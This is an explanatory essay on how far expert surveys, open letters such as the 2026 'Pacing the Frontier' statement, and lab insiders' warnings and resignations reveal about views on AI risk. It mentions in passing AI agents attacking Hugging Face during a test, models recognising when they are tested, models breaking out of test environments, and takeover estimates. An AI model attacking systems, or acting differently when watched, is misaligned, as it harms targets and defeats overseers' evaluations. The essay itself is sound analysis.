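Both large surveys date from 2024, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 and Coxon resigned that September. AI Impacts' figures were published in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered, so readers could easily mistake the answers for researchers' reaction to these events.

Researchers' expected dates for advanced AI have probably changed the most. The date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Views on pace may also have changed, since the share wanting much slower development had already grown from 5% to 9% between 2023 and 2024. It is harder to guess whether estimates of extinction risk have changed, because the median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes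 stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023 while AI improved greatly.

More recent evidence comes from smaller or differently chosen groups. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a fixed panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In late spring the institute also asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. That event is clearer than "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but the two are different, so comparing the answers can't show how views have changed since 2024. The panel gave its spring answers before the Hugging Face attack.

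In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Only 34% preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, so researchers might seem to have changed their minds.

The Cybernews poll is too weak to show that opinion has shifted. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 people at random from the whole field, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so a bare majority in the poll could be a minority of researchers. The total also combines people who want to slow down with people who want to stop, which are different policies. And AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic, while the Cybernews result concerns only frontier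 development. A researcher could want faster progress in medical AI and a pause at OpenAI. To find out whether opinion has shifted, someone would have to ask a new sample, chosen in the same way, the 2024 question in the same words.

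## What signing an open letter says about a signer's views

Readers of a survey can see how many invitees did not answer, but nobody has that number for an open letter. A list of signatories shows only the people who heard about the letter, agreed with it enough to sign, and were willing to say so. It does not distinguish people who read the letter and refused to sign from people the organisers never asked.

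A signature shows that a person chose to put their name on the text, but not why they signed or whether they agree with every sentence. The organisers' wording also affects how many people sign. A short or vague text gives people less to object to, so more members of any given group will sign it, but each signature reveals less about what the signer believes.

### Three letters from 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In the weeks before, the institute had directly signed up hundreds of researchers and people in industry. The public could sign too, and the letter had more than 50,000 signatures within two months.

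For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper written for a course, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. The paper was not peer reviewed, though the interviewees approved how it represented them. The students sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to early signatories from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people directly.

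Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed, and several did not think a pause was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the text. They worried instead about misinformation, job losses, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies.

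These signers all agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, and they signed to get someone's attention. Some wanted to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, while others wanted to prod regulators or alert the public. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said he signed because "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

The study can't show how many of the 50,000 signatories felt the same way. Only about a quarter of the people the students approached took part, and those with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. But Vardi's case alone shows that someone can sign a letter prominently while rejecting most of it. Most of the 37 participants did not fear extinction, so a journalist who wrote that the signatories did would have been wrong about them.

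The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement followed two months later. The center said it had kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a reference page, Bengio and Russell supported the pause letter, but almost no leaders of AI companies did apart from Elon Musk. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the extinction statement, which described a worse outcome but called for no restrictions. Lab leaders evidently found it easier to endorse an alarming warning than a call for restrictions.

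The Center hoped to create "common knowledge", which in the technical sense requires everyone to know something, to know that the others know it, and to know that the others know that they know it. A researcher may suspect that most of her colleagues are worried, but if she thinks each of them feels alone in this, she won't expect any of them to speak up.

In July 2023 BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, wrote and circulated a letter to counter "A.I. doom". Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'*, reported that it had more than 1,370 signatories, most of them based in Britain, including business founders, chief executives and academics. They signed a statement that AI is not an existential threat and will be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". It is unclear whether this condition also applies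 to the claim that AI is not an existential threat. A signatory who thought it did could have signed while believing that AI would be extremely dangerous if people made the wrong decisions.

The signatories wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards for AI jobs, a natural demand for a professional institute to make. Rashik Parmar, the head of BCS, said the letter "shows the tech community doesn't believe it ends with the nightmare scenario". But BCS collected the names itself and most were British, so the list can't show what the tech community as a whole believes. Comparing totals doesn't settle the matter either, since the skeptics' letter had about four times as many names as the extinction statement's first-day list, while the pause letter had more than thirty times as many as the skeptics' letter.

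### A ban until scientists agree

The Future of Life Institute organised another letter in October 2025, the superintelligence petition that Prince Harry, Bannon and Hinton signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The institute's open letters page lists about 134,000 signatures for it.

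The petition makes expert consensus on safety a condition for lifting its proposed ban on superintelligence, and does not claim that such a consensus exists. Disagreement among experts, which critics of AI regulation often cite as a reason not to restrict the technology, would therefore keep the ban in force. Signatories can think that the chance of disaster is small, or that nobody knows what it is, as long as they want proof of safety first. But they do commit themselves to a ban, which is far more than signatories of the extinction statement committed to.

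The condition does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or who decides when they have. If nine in ten had to agree, a small minority, including people who oppose superintelligence for reasons unrelated to safety, could keep the ban in place indefinitely. If a bare majority were enough, governments could lift the ban while nearly half of the scientists expected a loss of control. Companies that wanted the ban lifted would also gain from making scientists appear to agree, and the geneticists' report on radiation shows that experts can present themselves as agreeing when they do not.

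The Future of Life Institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the signatures it publishes. It marks a signature as verified if it has been in direct contact with the person or if the person has publicly declared their support. These checks help confirm that the people listed signed the letter, but not that they know anything about AI.

### The 2026 letter on pacing AI development

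On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it. The table compares it with the earlier letters.

| Letter | Who could sign | What it called for | Reported signatures |
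|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Anyone | A six-month halt to training the largest models | Over 50,000 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Experts and public figures | Priority for reducing the risk | Over 350 on the first day |
| BCS letter, July 2023 | People in technology, mostly in Britain | Professional standards and regulation | Over 1,370 |
| Superintelligence petition, October 2025 | Anyone | A ban until two conditions hold | About 134,000 |
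| Pacing letter, July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | Tools for controlling the pace of development | 1,134 at launch |

The two letters with the strongest demands have by far the most signatures, because anyone could sign them. The number of signatures depends mainly on how many people the organisers allowed to sign, so it is a poor measure of how popular a demand is among experts.

The pacing letter says that AI could greatly improve the future but that this is not guaranteed. It says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that progress will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It adds that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government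 to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops.

This wording commits the signatories to very little. They ask for tools but take no position on when to use them. The statement about automation describes what companies believe, so an employee who disagrees with her bosses about it could still sign. The letter does not mention extinction.

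In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi supports the letter and thinks its authors found the best available balance between how much to say and who would sign. He credits them with asking for preparation rather than immediate action, choosing "pacing" over "pause" or "slowdown", and leaving out the full extent of the danger. He believes the word "stop" would have lost them many signatures.

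thezvi also quotes a criticism by Soares, who thought the letter was progress but too mild. Soares objected that "not guaranteed" obscures a disagreement between experts who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. He also suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while signatories meant AI replacing humanity. thezvi replied that this ambiguity was deliberate and correct.

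thezvi praises the letter for not requiring its signers to be terrified, which is probably right as advice on how to collect names. But the wording that won over so many people also makes it harder to tell what they believe. thezvi still concludes from the letter that many lab employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. Some of them are, but one can't learn that from their signatures.

### Who signed

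akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list posted on the code-sharing site GitHub on launch day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave a name and 267 were anonymous. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The list continued to grow, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave a total of 1,324 on 2 August.

Visitors to the letter's website first see the names of 20 signers, most of them senior, and have to click to see more. The list opens with John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. Amodei is seventh. Further down, the list includes software engineers and research scientists, but also a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta. It would therefore be inaccurate to call the signers "AI researchers" rather than "employees of frontier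 AI companies."

Amodei's signature and the recruiter's each add one name to the count, but they mean different things. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as complaining, "It is their company. They could just stop." A chief executive who signs is asking for limits on everyone that he has not imposed on his own company, although the letter's point about competition at least partly answers Sinofsky's complaint. An engineer can't stop her company, so her signature is closer to a plea to the people who could.

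Each comment on the website lists the signatory's employer and often a job title, but according to a note, the comments are personal and do not necessarily represent the company's views. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, which makes the distinction hard to keep in mind, because the text an Anthropic employee signed as an individual is also her employer's position.

Some people sign more than one letter, so adding up the totals of different letters counts them more than once. At least six of the first fifty people listed on the Center for AI Safety's page also signed in 2026: Amodei, Schulman, Ilya Sutskever, Wojciech Zaremba, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan. Their listed jobs can also change. Song and Dragan appeared as Berkeley professors in 2023, but in 2026 Song appeared as a vice president at Meta and Dragan as a vice president at Google.

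Hubinger and Coxon also signed. A reader could not have told from the signatures that, less than two months later, Coxon would resign from Anthropic in protest while Amodei continued to run it.

### What the signatories wrote in their own words

At launch, 70 signatories had added a public comment. The comments that akrolsmir copied show how many questions the letter leaves open.

| Question | One signatory | Another signatory |
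|---|---|---|
| Is the current pace dangerous? | Max Kaufmann (Anthropic) is "quite scared" of it | Jeremy Hadfield (Anthropic) does not think it is dangerous yet |
| Will we need to slow down? | David Clyde (OpenAI) fears every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future | Song (Meta) thinks we may never need deliberate pacing |
| Would slowing down do any harm? | Luke Bennett (Anthropic) sees nothing to lose if everyone does it | Danny Sawyer (Google) thinks a careless attempt could do more harm than good |
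| How far should governments go? | Francesca Surraco (Anthropic) wants binding oversight now | Joshua Achiam (OpenAI) hopes the tools will not be "expansive or excessive" |
| What about China? | Michael Thiessen (Google) wants to work with it | Dylan Moore (OpenAI) wants the United States to keep its lead |

The signatories agree on the letter's request, so The Decoder goes a little too far when it concludes from comments like these that they don't agree with each other. Even on the request, though, Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that people would need much more clarity about what it means to pace AI development.

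The comments show that the signatories include people who want a slowdown soon and people who hope there will never be one. Only about 6% of signatories commented, so the comments can't show how common each view is.

### What the headlines said they wanted

Gold's CNN story, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development*, opens by saying that top staffers had urged the US government to slow the pace of development. Her second paragraph gives the actual request, which was for tools that would make it possible to control the pace. A reader who stopped at the opening would wrongly believe that Song and Hadfield had called for a slowdown.

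Other outlets described the letter more accurately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, made clear that the signatories wanted a way to slow down if necessary. The Next Web referred to "a way to slow AI down" and said this was not a call to stop. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* is accurate but so general that it leaves out the question of pace. Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, used the word "regulation", which does not appear in the letter, although the letter's "governance tools" could well include it.

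People can also make the letter sound milder than some of its signatories are. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". That may be true of those he talked to, but Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban might become urgent in the near future. CNN's headline and Wildeford's remark each attribute the views of some signatories to all of them.

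### How many of the people who could have signed did

The organisers limited the letter to employees of certain companies, so it is possible, unusually, to estimate roughly how many people could have signed. Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories on the evening of launch day with the number of employees LinkedIn showed for each company. thezvi reproduces his figures.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
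|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These are estimates, because LinkedIn headcounts are not official and some people don't update their profiles or don't have one. Trask counted signatories by searching the website for company names, which could count a person twice if the name also appears in their job title. The Google row has a larger problem, because the list includes employees from all over Google, among them a security officer at Google Cloud, but the headcount seems to cover only DeepMind. The share for Google as a whole must be much lower.

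Despite this, the overall figure is fairly stable. The slightly smaller counts in the GitHub copy give 4.0%. Even if all 1,324 people who had signed by 2 August worked at these three companies, the share would be about 5%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 96% of employees disagreed. Let *h* be the share of employees who heard about the letter in time, *a* the share of those who agreed with it, and *w* the share of those who were willing to sign. The share who signed is then

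*h* × *a* × *w*

If all the staff heard about the letter, 8% agreed with it, and half of those were willing to sign, 4% would sign. The same share would sign if half the staff heard about it, 80% of them agreed, and a tenth of those were willing to sign. So we can't tell from the number of signatures whether a small minority or a large majority supported the letter.

Differences in signing rates between companies may also reflect more than their employees' views. Anthropic's rate was about three times OpenAI's, perhaps because its staff are more worried. Its chief executive and several co-founders had also signed, so its employees may have been more likely to hear about the letter or have felt safer signing it. The 267 anonymous signatories are some evidence that willingness to sign mattered, since they agreed with the letter but did not want their names published. Presumably other people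 agreed with it but did not sign at all.

The share was probably higher among senior researchers, as thezvi points out, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on well-known people. Nobody has published how many senior researchers there were to ask. The organisers could make their letter much more informative by reporting how many people they approached at each company and how many declined.

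### "Broad agreement across the field"

Anthropic responded to the letter on X, writing that it was "glad to see broad agreement across the field". Its statement to CNN added that the agreement was on the need for tools to pace AI development, "including the ability to slow it". The longer version is better because it states what people agreed on. The letter doesn't ask for an ability to slow AI in those words, but it is hard to see how anyone could "buy time" without one.

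There is some basis for calling the agreement broad, since senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines signed alongside Anthropic's founders, though their companies compete fiercely. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that such "strong consensus" among bitter rivals was a warning we should heed. Loyalty to one employer can't explain agreement between competitors, so their signatures are better evidence of broad agreement than the same number from a single company. The 1,134 signers' opinions are still far from independent, because people in one industry share many influences.

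The phrase "across the field" is harder to defend. Government researchers and academics without a job at an AI company could not sign the letter. At launch, 47% of the signatories worked for Anthropic, so the agreement the company welcomed came partly from its own staff. thezvi notes that xAI, Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described his rivals' discourse as "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

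In the same week, a group of companies led by Microsoft published a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison counted 235 companies among its signatories. This letter is weaker evidence against Anthropic's claim than it appears. The two letters address different questions, although The Next Web contrasts them as "opposite instincts". A company can want open models today and a way to slow the most advanced research later, and OpenAI signed one letter and endorsed the other.

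Two days after the launch, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) began with the claim that America's AI architects were "converging on a chilling consensus" that the pace of progress might soon demand a slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed, was glad that "this is consensus across labs". Signatures from about 4% of employees at the three labs with the most signatories neither establish a consensus nor rule one out. It would have been accurate to write that these employees, and senior figures at several rival labs, want governments to help develop ways of controlling the pace of AI.

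### Why letters can still be worth signing

Letters can show people that others share a view they had kept to themselves. Suppose that 60 of the 100 researchers at a company privately want the option of slowing down, but each thinks only 10 colleagues agree. Each would speak up if she thought at least 30 agreed. So nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm that few agree. If an organiser collects 40 names in private and publishes them together, nobody has to go first, and the other 20 learn that they can speak too.

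An anonymous survey could correct researchers' guess about how many agree, but it would not tell them who does or commit anyone to saying so again. Schulman wrote that he signed the pacing letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google who also signed, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various labs, and in China and the United States, see that the others also think AI needs to slow down. The letter doesn't claim that they all think so, but his account of why public agreement matters is sound, because a lab that would slow down only if its rivals did needs to know that they are open to it.

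A list of signatories can also make a view respectable. Colleagues will find it harder to dismiss an employee who raises the subject at work as a crank if she can point out that their company's chief scientist has signed. Peter Reiner, a University of British Columbia professor who signed the pause letter, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. A reader of thezvi's post who sometimes talks to policymakers made a similar point about politicians, saying they know they can't judge the subject themselves and find credible public signals useful. Another reader doubted that the letter would change US policy. He thought employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, and recalled that physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons had little influence.

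A list of signatories doesn't show what share of researchers support a letter, but it does show the minimum number who do. That is enough to refute the claim that nobody at the labs is worried or that only outsiders want governments involved. Vardi and others signed a letter they mostly disagreed with, so the minimum applies only to the letter's general sentiment, not to each sentence in it.

After the letter came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who writes scenarios of AI's future, became more optimistic that people would choose wisely and published revised probabilities. He called them guesses and said they also reflected other recent evidence. From the letter, he had learned about the people who build AI and what they were prepared to say in public. A thousand signatures are good evidence of that, but they add little to what is known about how dangerous AI is.

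A mistaken reading of the signatures can also become common knowledge. Most employees at the labs will have read the news coverage but not the 70 comments. The signatures show only that people wanted the option of a slowdown. If CNN's headline convinces employees that their colleagues want one now, those who agree will feel encouraged and the rest may keep quiet.

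## How an employer affects the weight of a warning

Newspapers covered *Pacing the Frontier* mainly because everyone who signed it worked for an AI company. A job at such a company can increase or reduce the weight of a person's warning, and readers who consider only one of these effects will trust insiders too much or dismiss them too easily. Employees see systems that outsiders cannot. They and their employers can also gain or lose from what they say. People who join or leave labs may already differ from others in how much they worry, and some employees never speak in public.

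### What employees can see

Lab employees work with models before release and learn of failures that their company may never publish. In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Mills (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that models know when people are testing them, which he calls "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Access matters most for claims like this one, because it concerns something already happening and his former colleagues could contradict him if it were false.

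Access helps much less with forecasts of extinction, because neither Coxon nor Hubinger claims to have seen a system that could cause it. Coxon told CNN that there is "no risk of extinction" right now, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* reports that Hubinger also thinks the risk from present models is low. Both fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help. They know more than outsiders about how fast models are improving and how well safety methods work, but their forecasts of extinction are still extrapolations from that knowledge.

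Outsiders judge AI by products on sale and incidents that companies disclose, so they tend to learn of new abilities late. A public that heard only from outsiders would probably underestimate what AI can do. Security experts have less access to unreleased models but more experience with attacks. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that these experts argue the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

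One could measure the effect of access by comparing a person's estimates before and after gaining it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano was speaking only for himself. In April 2023, when he ran a nonprofit research centre, he had published an estimate of 22%. Only the later figure assumes that nobody slows down, so the two aren't comparable and don't show that his new position changed his mind. His evidence also includes the Hugging Face attack, which anyone can read about.

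### Who gains from a warning

People often suspect that warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. When Hubinger gave his estimate, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw his post as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing.

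Some also suspect that labs warn about AI's dangers to win favorable laws. Novak (2026), in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*, reports that Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, seems to think the labs want the government to cap what they owe when their models cause harm. Karp sells AI software himself and has customers to reassure, so his remark needs the same scrutiny as the warnings. Others suspect that large labs want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. There is some evidence against this. According to thezvi in *AI #191*, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with rules would presumably have sought a stronger bill, though it might also propose a weak one to head off stricter rules.

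A real slowdown would cost the labs revenue, and much of their share value rests on expected growth. Whether a warning serves the speaker's interests therefore depends on what he asks for. An executive who says only that AI is dangerous risks little and may gain attention. One who asks the government to halt his own company's research risks a great deal if he thinks the government might do it. An offer to slow down if every rival does too falls in between, because the company gives up nothing until its rivals accept.

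A warning that AI is extremely dangerous deserves the most suspicion when the speaker adds that their own company is the one to trust with it. In *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Chivers (2026) reports Coxon's description of Anthropic as a company that races because it believes it is the only responsible lab. Its staff may sincerely believe this, but the belief is also very convenient for them.

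Employees also have their own interests. Many own shares, which gives them some of the company's motives. A safety researcher's job also depends on other people taking the danger seriously, and if she said the problem was solved, she would be giving her employer a reason to close her team. This pushes her towards alarm, and it applies equally to staff at nonprofits that campaign about AI.

Commercial interest therefore probably leads the public to hear too much about extremely powerful future systems and too little about defects in current products that would put off customers.

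### How far a warning should change a reader's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why these motives matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high, by whatever standard she uses. The 10% is her confidence in that claim and not her estimate of the chance of extinction. She then hears a warning. Her new odds are

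prior odds × (chance of the warning if the risk is high ÷ chance of the warning if the risk is low)

Her prior odds are 1 to 9. If the warning is 1.2 times as likely when the risk is high as when it isn't, her odds become 1.2 to 9, a probability of 1.2/10.2, or about 12%. If the warning is 4 times as likely, her odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. The table shows how such ratios could arise. All the numbers are invented.

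| What the reader learns | Chance of this if the risk is high | Chance of this if the risk is low | Ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who gains from attention gives a warning | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% |
| An employee who will lose her shares gives a warning | 8% | 2% | 4 | 31% |
| The same employee says nothing | 92% | 98% | 0.94 | 9.4% |

The executive's warning barely changes the reader's mind, because he would probably have given it even if the risk were low. The employee rarely warns anyone, but she is much more likely to do so when the risk is high than when it is low. That is why a statement against the speaker's own interest usually counts for more. American courts reason similarly when they admit some second-hand statements that a reasonable person would have made only if she believed them.

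A company's share prospectus is an example of a warning with a ratio close to 1. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to tell investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Such a warning can be in a company's interest, because investors can sue if it leaves out a serious risk. Its lawyers would therefore want the warning included whether the directors privately put the chance at 1% or 50%.

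Sacrifice shows only that a speaker is sincere. A perfectly honest researcher might warn people whenever she believes the risk is high. If she has a 60% chance of believing this when the risk is high and a 50% chance when it is low, her warning has a ratio of 1.2, the same as the executive's, even if she gave up a fortune to make it. To get a ratio of 4, she would also have to be good at judging the risk.

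### When a resignation costs little

A resignation is not a statement against interest if the person was about to retire, already owned their shares outright or had a better job waiting. It may still be informative for other reasons.

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, when he was 75 and had worked there for about ten years. He told the New York Times that part of him now regretted his life's work. On Twitter he denied leaving to criticise Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and he also gave his age as a reason for retiring. By leaving, he probably gave up little that he needed. His departure removed a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to take his later statements as his own opinion. Expressing regret was harder than leaving, since few scientists like to say that their best-known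 work may have been a mistake. Doyle, a newsletter writer, reports that after leaving, Hinton estimated a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years.

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic, a rival whose reputation benefits when people think OpenAI is careless. His complaint was still strong evidence about OpenAI, because he had been describing his own department, which he knew better than almost anyone.

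Readers also need to know why a researcher resigned. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists Alex Turner among the researchers who left over "fears of AI doom", but adds that he quit Google DeepMind after it signed a Pentagon deal that permitted "killer drones". Someone can resign over autonomous weapons without expecting AI to wipe out humanity.

### Who joins, who stays and who leaves

A lab's safety team attracts people who already worry about AI, so their alarm can't all come from what they saw at work. Anthropic as a whole likewise began with people who were already concerned, since its founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. Journalists who want a comment on danger tend to turn to safety teams and people who have resigned, so the public hears more alarm than it would from employees picked at random.

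If the most worried employees leave, those who stay will on average be less worried, and a later staff survey would understate how worried people who had worked there became. But people who stay aren't necessarily calm. NDTV gives three common reasons for continuing to build AI. Some people think the benefits justify the risk, others think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and others fear that a less responsible company will build it first. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could hold any of these views.

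Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The remark, quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), could mean that people worry more as they learn more. But Anthropic's most senior people founded the company because they were already worried, and they may have promoted colleagues who agreed with them. The pattern would be stronger evidence that learning more makes people worry if it appeared at a company whose founders had not been concerned about safety.

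Selection also affects how much a resignation should change a reader's belief. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, and each has a 0.8% chance of resigning in public protest if the risk is high and a 0.2% chance if it is low. Any particular employee is four times as likely to resign if the risk is high, as before. But a reader usually hears of an employee only because she resigned. If the employees decide independently, the chance that at least one resigns is over 99.9% if the risk is high and about 98% if it is low. News that somebody has resigned should therefore raise a reader's belief that the risk is high from 10% to only about 10.2%.

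The number of resignations is far more informative. In this example, we would expect about 16 if the risk is high and four if it is low. But real employees influence each other, so several resignations in a month may all follow from the first. A reader who decided in advance to watch one well-informed person, and then saw her resign, could use the full ratio of 4.

### What employees don't say

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were most of what they owned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then told former employees it would not enforce the terms.

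Kokotajlo, the forecaster, had refused to sign when he left OpenAI that year. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, according to the New York Times. OpenAI changed its policy, so he could keep them. His refusal is still one of the clearest statements against interest in the field, because he thought the money was gone when he made it.

The agreements barred criticism of OpenAI, but not opinions about AI in general. A signer could still say publicly that AI might kill everyone, but not that OpenAI had rushed a particular safety test. Ordinary confidentiality agreements, which protect a company's technical secrets, also leave the public with many general warnings and few checkable details. A former employee's warning may be vague because the speaker has nothing specific to report or because the speaker is not free to report it.

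In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, and Nanda was among those who gave their names. The signatories asked companies not to enforce bans on criticism about risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow because it mostly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The letter is evidence that employees who stay silent may still have concerns, though it doesn't show how large the risks are.

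If contracts make the employee in the table ten times less likely to speak, the chance of a warning falls from 8% to 0.8% when the risk is high, and from 2% to 0.2% when it is low. A warning from her still has a likelihood ratio of 4, but her silence now lowers the reader's belief only from 10% to about 9.9%, so it is very weak evidence that the risk is low.

People also keep quiet out of loyalty or fear of looking foolish. In the version of a New York Times story carried by The Irish Times, Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, said people had long avoided speaking too publicly because they feared seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". This kind of silence means the public hears less alarm than people feel. But at a company whose leaders regularly warn of catastrophe, an employee who thinks the warnings are nonsense may be just as reluctant to say so.

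The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) followed six people after they raised concerns under their own names. Three founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account. One still works for the company they complained about, and another won in court but cannot find work. Speaking out can end a career or start a new one, so not every whistleblower has made a sacrifice. AIWI also counted sixteen cases of insiders raising concerns anonymously through journalists in the year to February 2026. It found these disclosures more specific, if anything, than the named ones. This fits the idea that people who give their names keep to generalities, though anonymous sources are harder for readers to assess.

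### Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 when he resigned on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, mostly at OpenAI. NDTV reported "a three-year stint" at Anthropic, but he told Mills he had been there only four months, so he had seen much less of the company than some readers would have thought.

He left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, so leaving was a real sacrifice. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was true of Anthropic, but he still had shares in OpenAI, which could gain value if his warning just served as good publicity for the industry. But he also said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, which would probably lower the value of those shares. On balance, he was speaking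 against his financial interest. He also built models rather than working on a safety team, so his alarm isn't explained by worried people being more likely to choose safety work.

His sacrifice is good evidence that he was frightened, but weaker evidence that Anthropic had done something wrong. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was predicting that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Mills's headline calls him a whistleblower, but he did not claim to have uncovered the kind of misconduct that whistleblowers usually report. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains his position more carefully. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such pressure, though he had not called it fake, and he thought private companies should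 not be deciding alone whether to build this technology.

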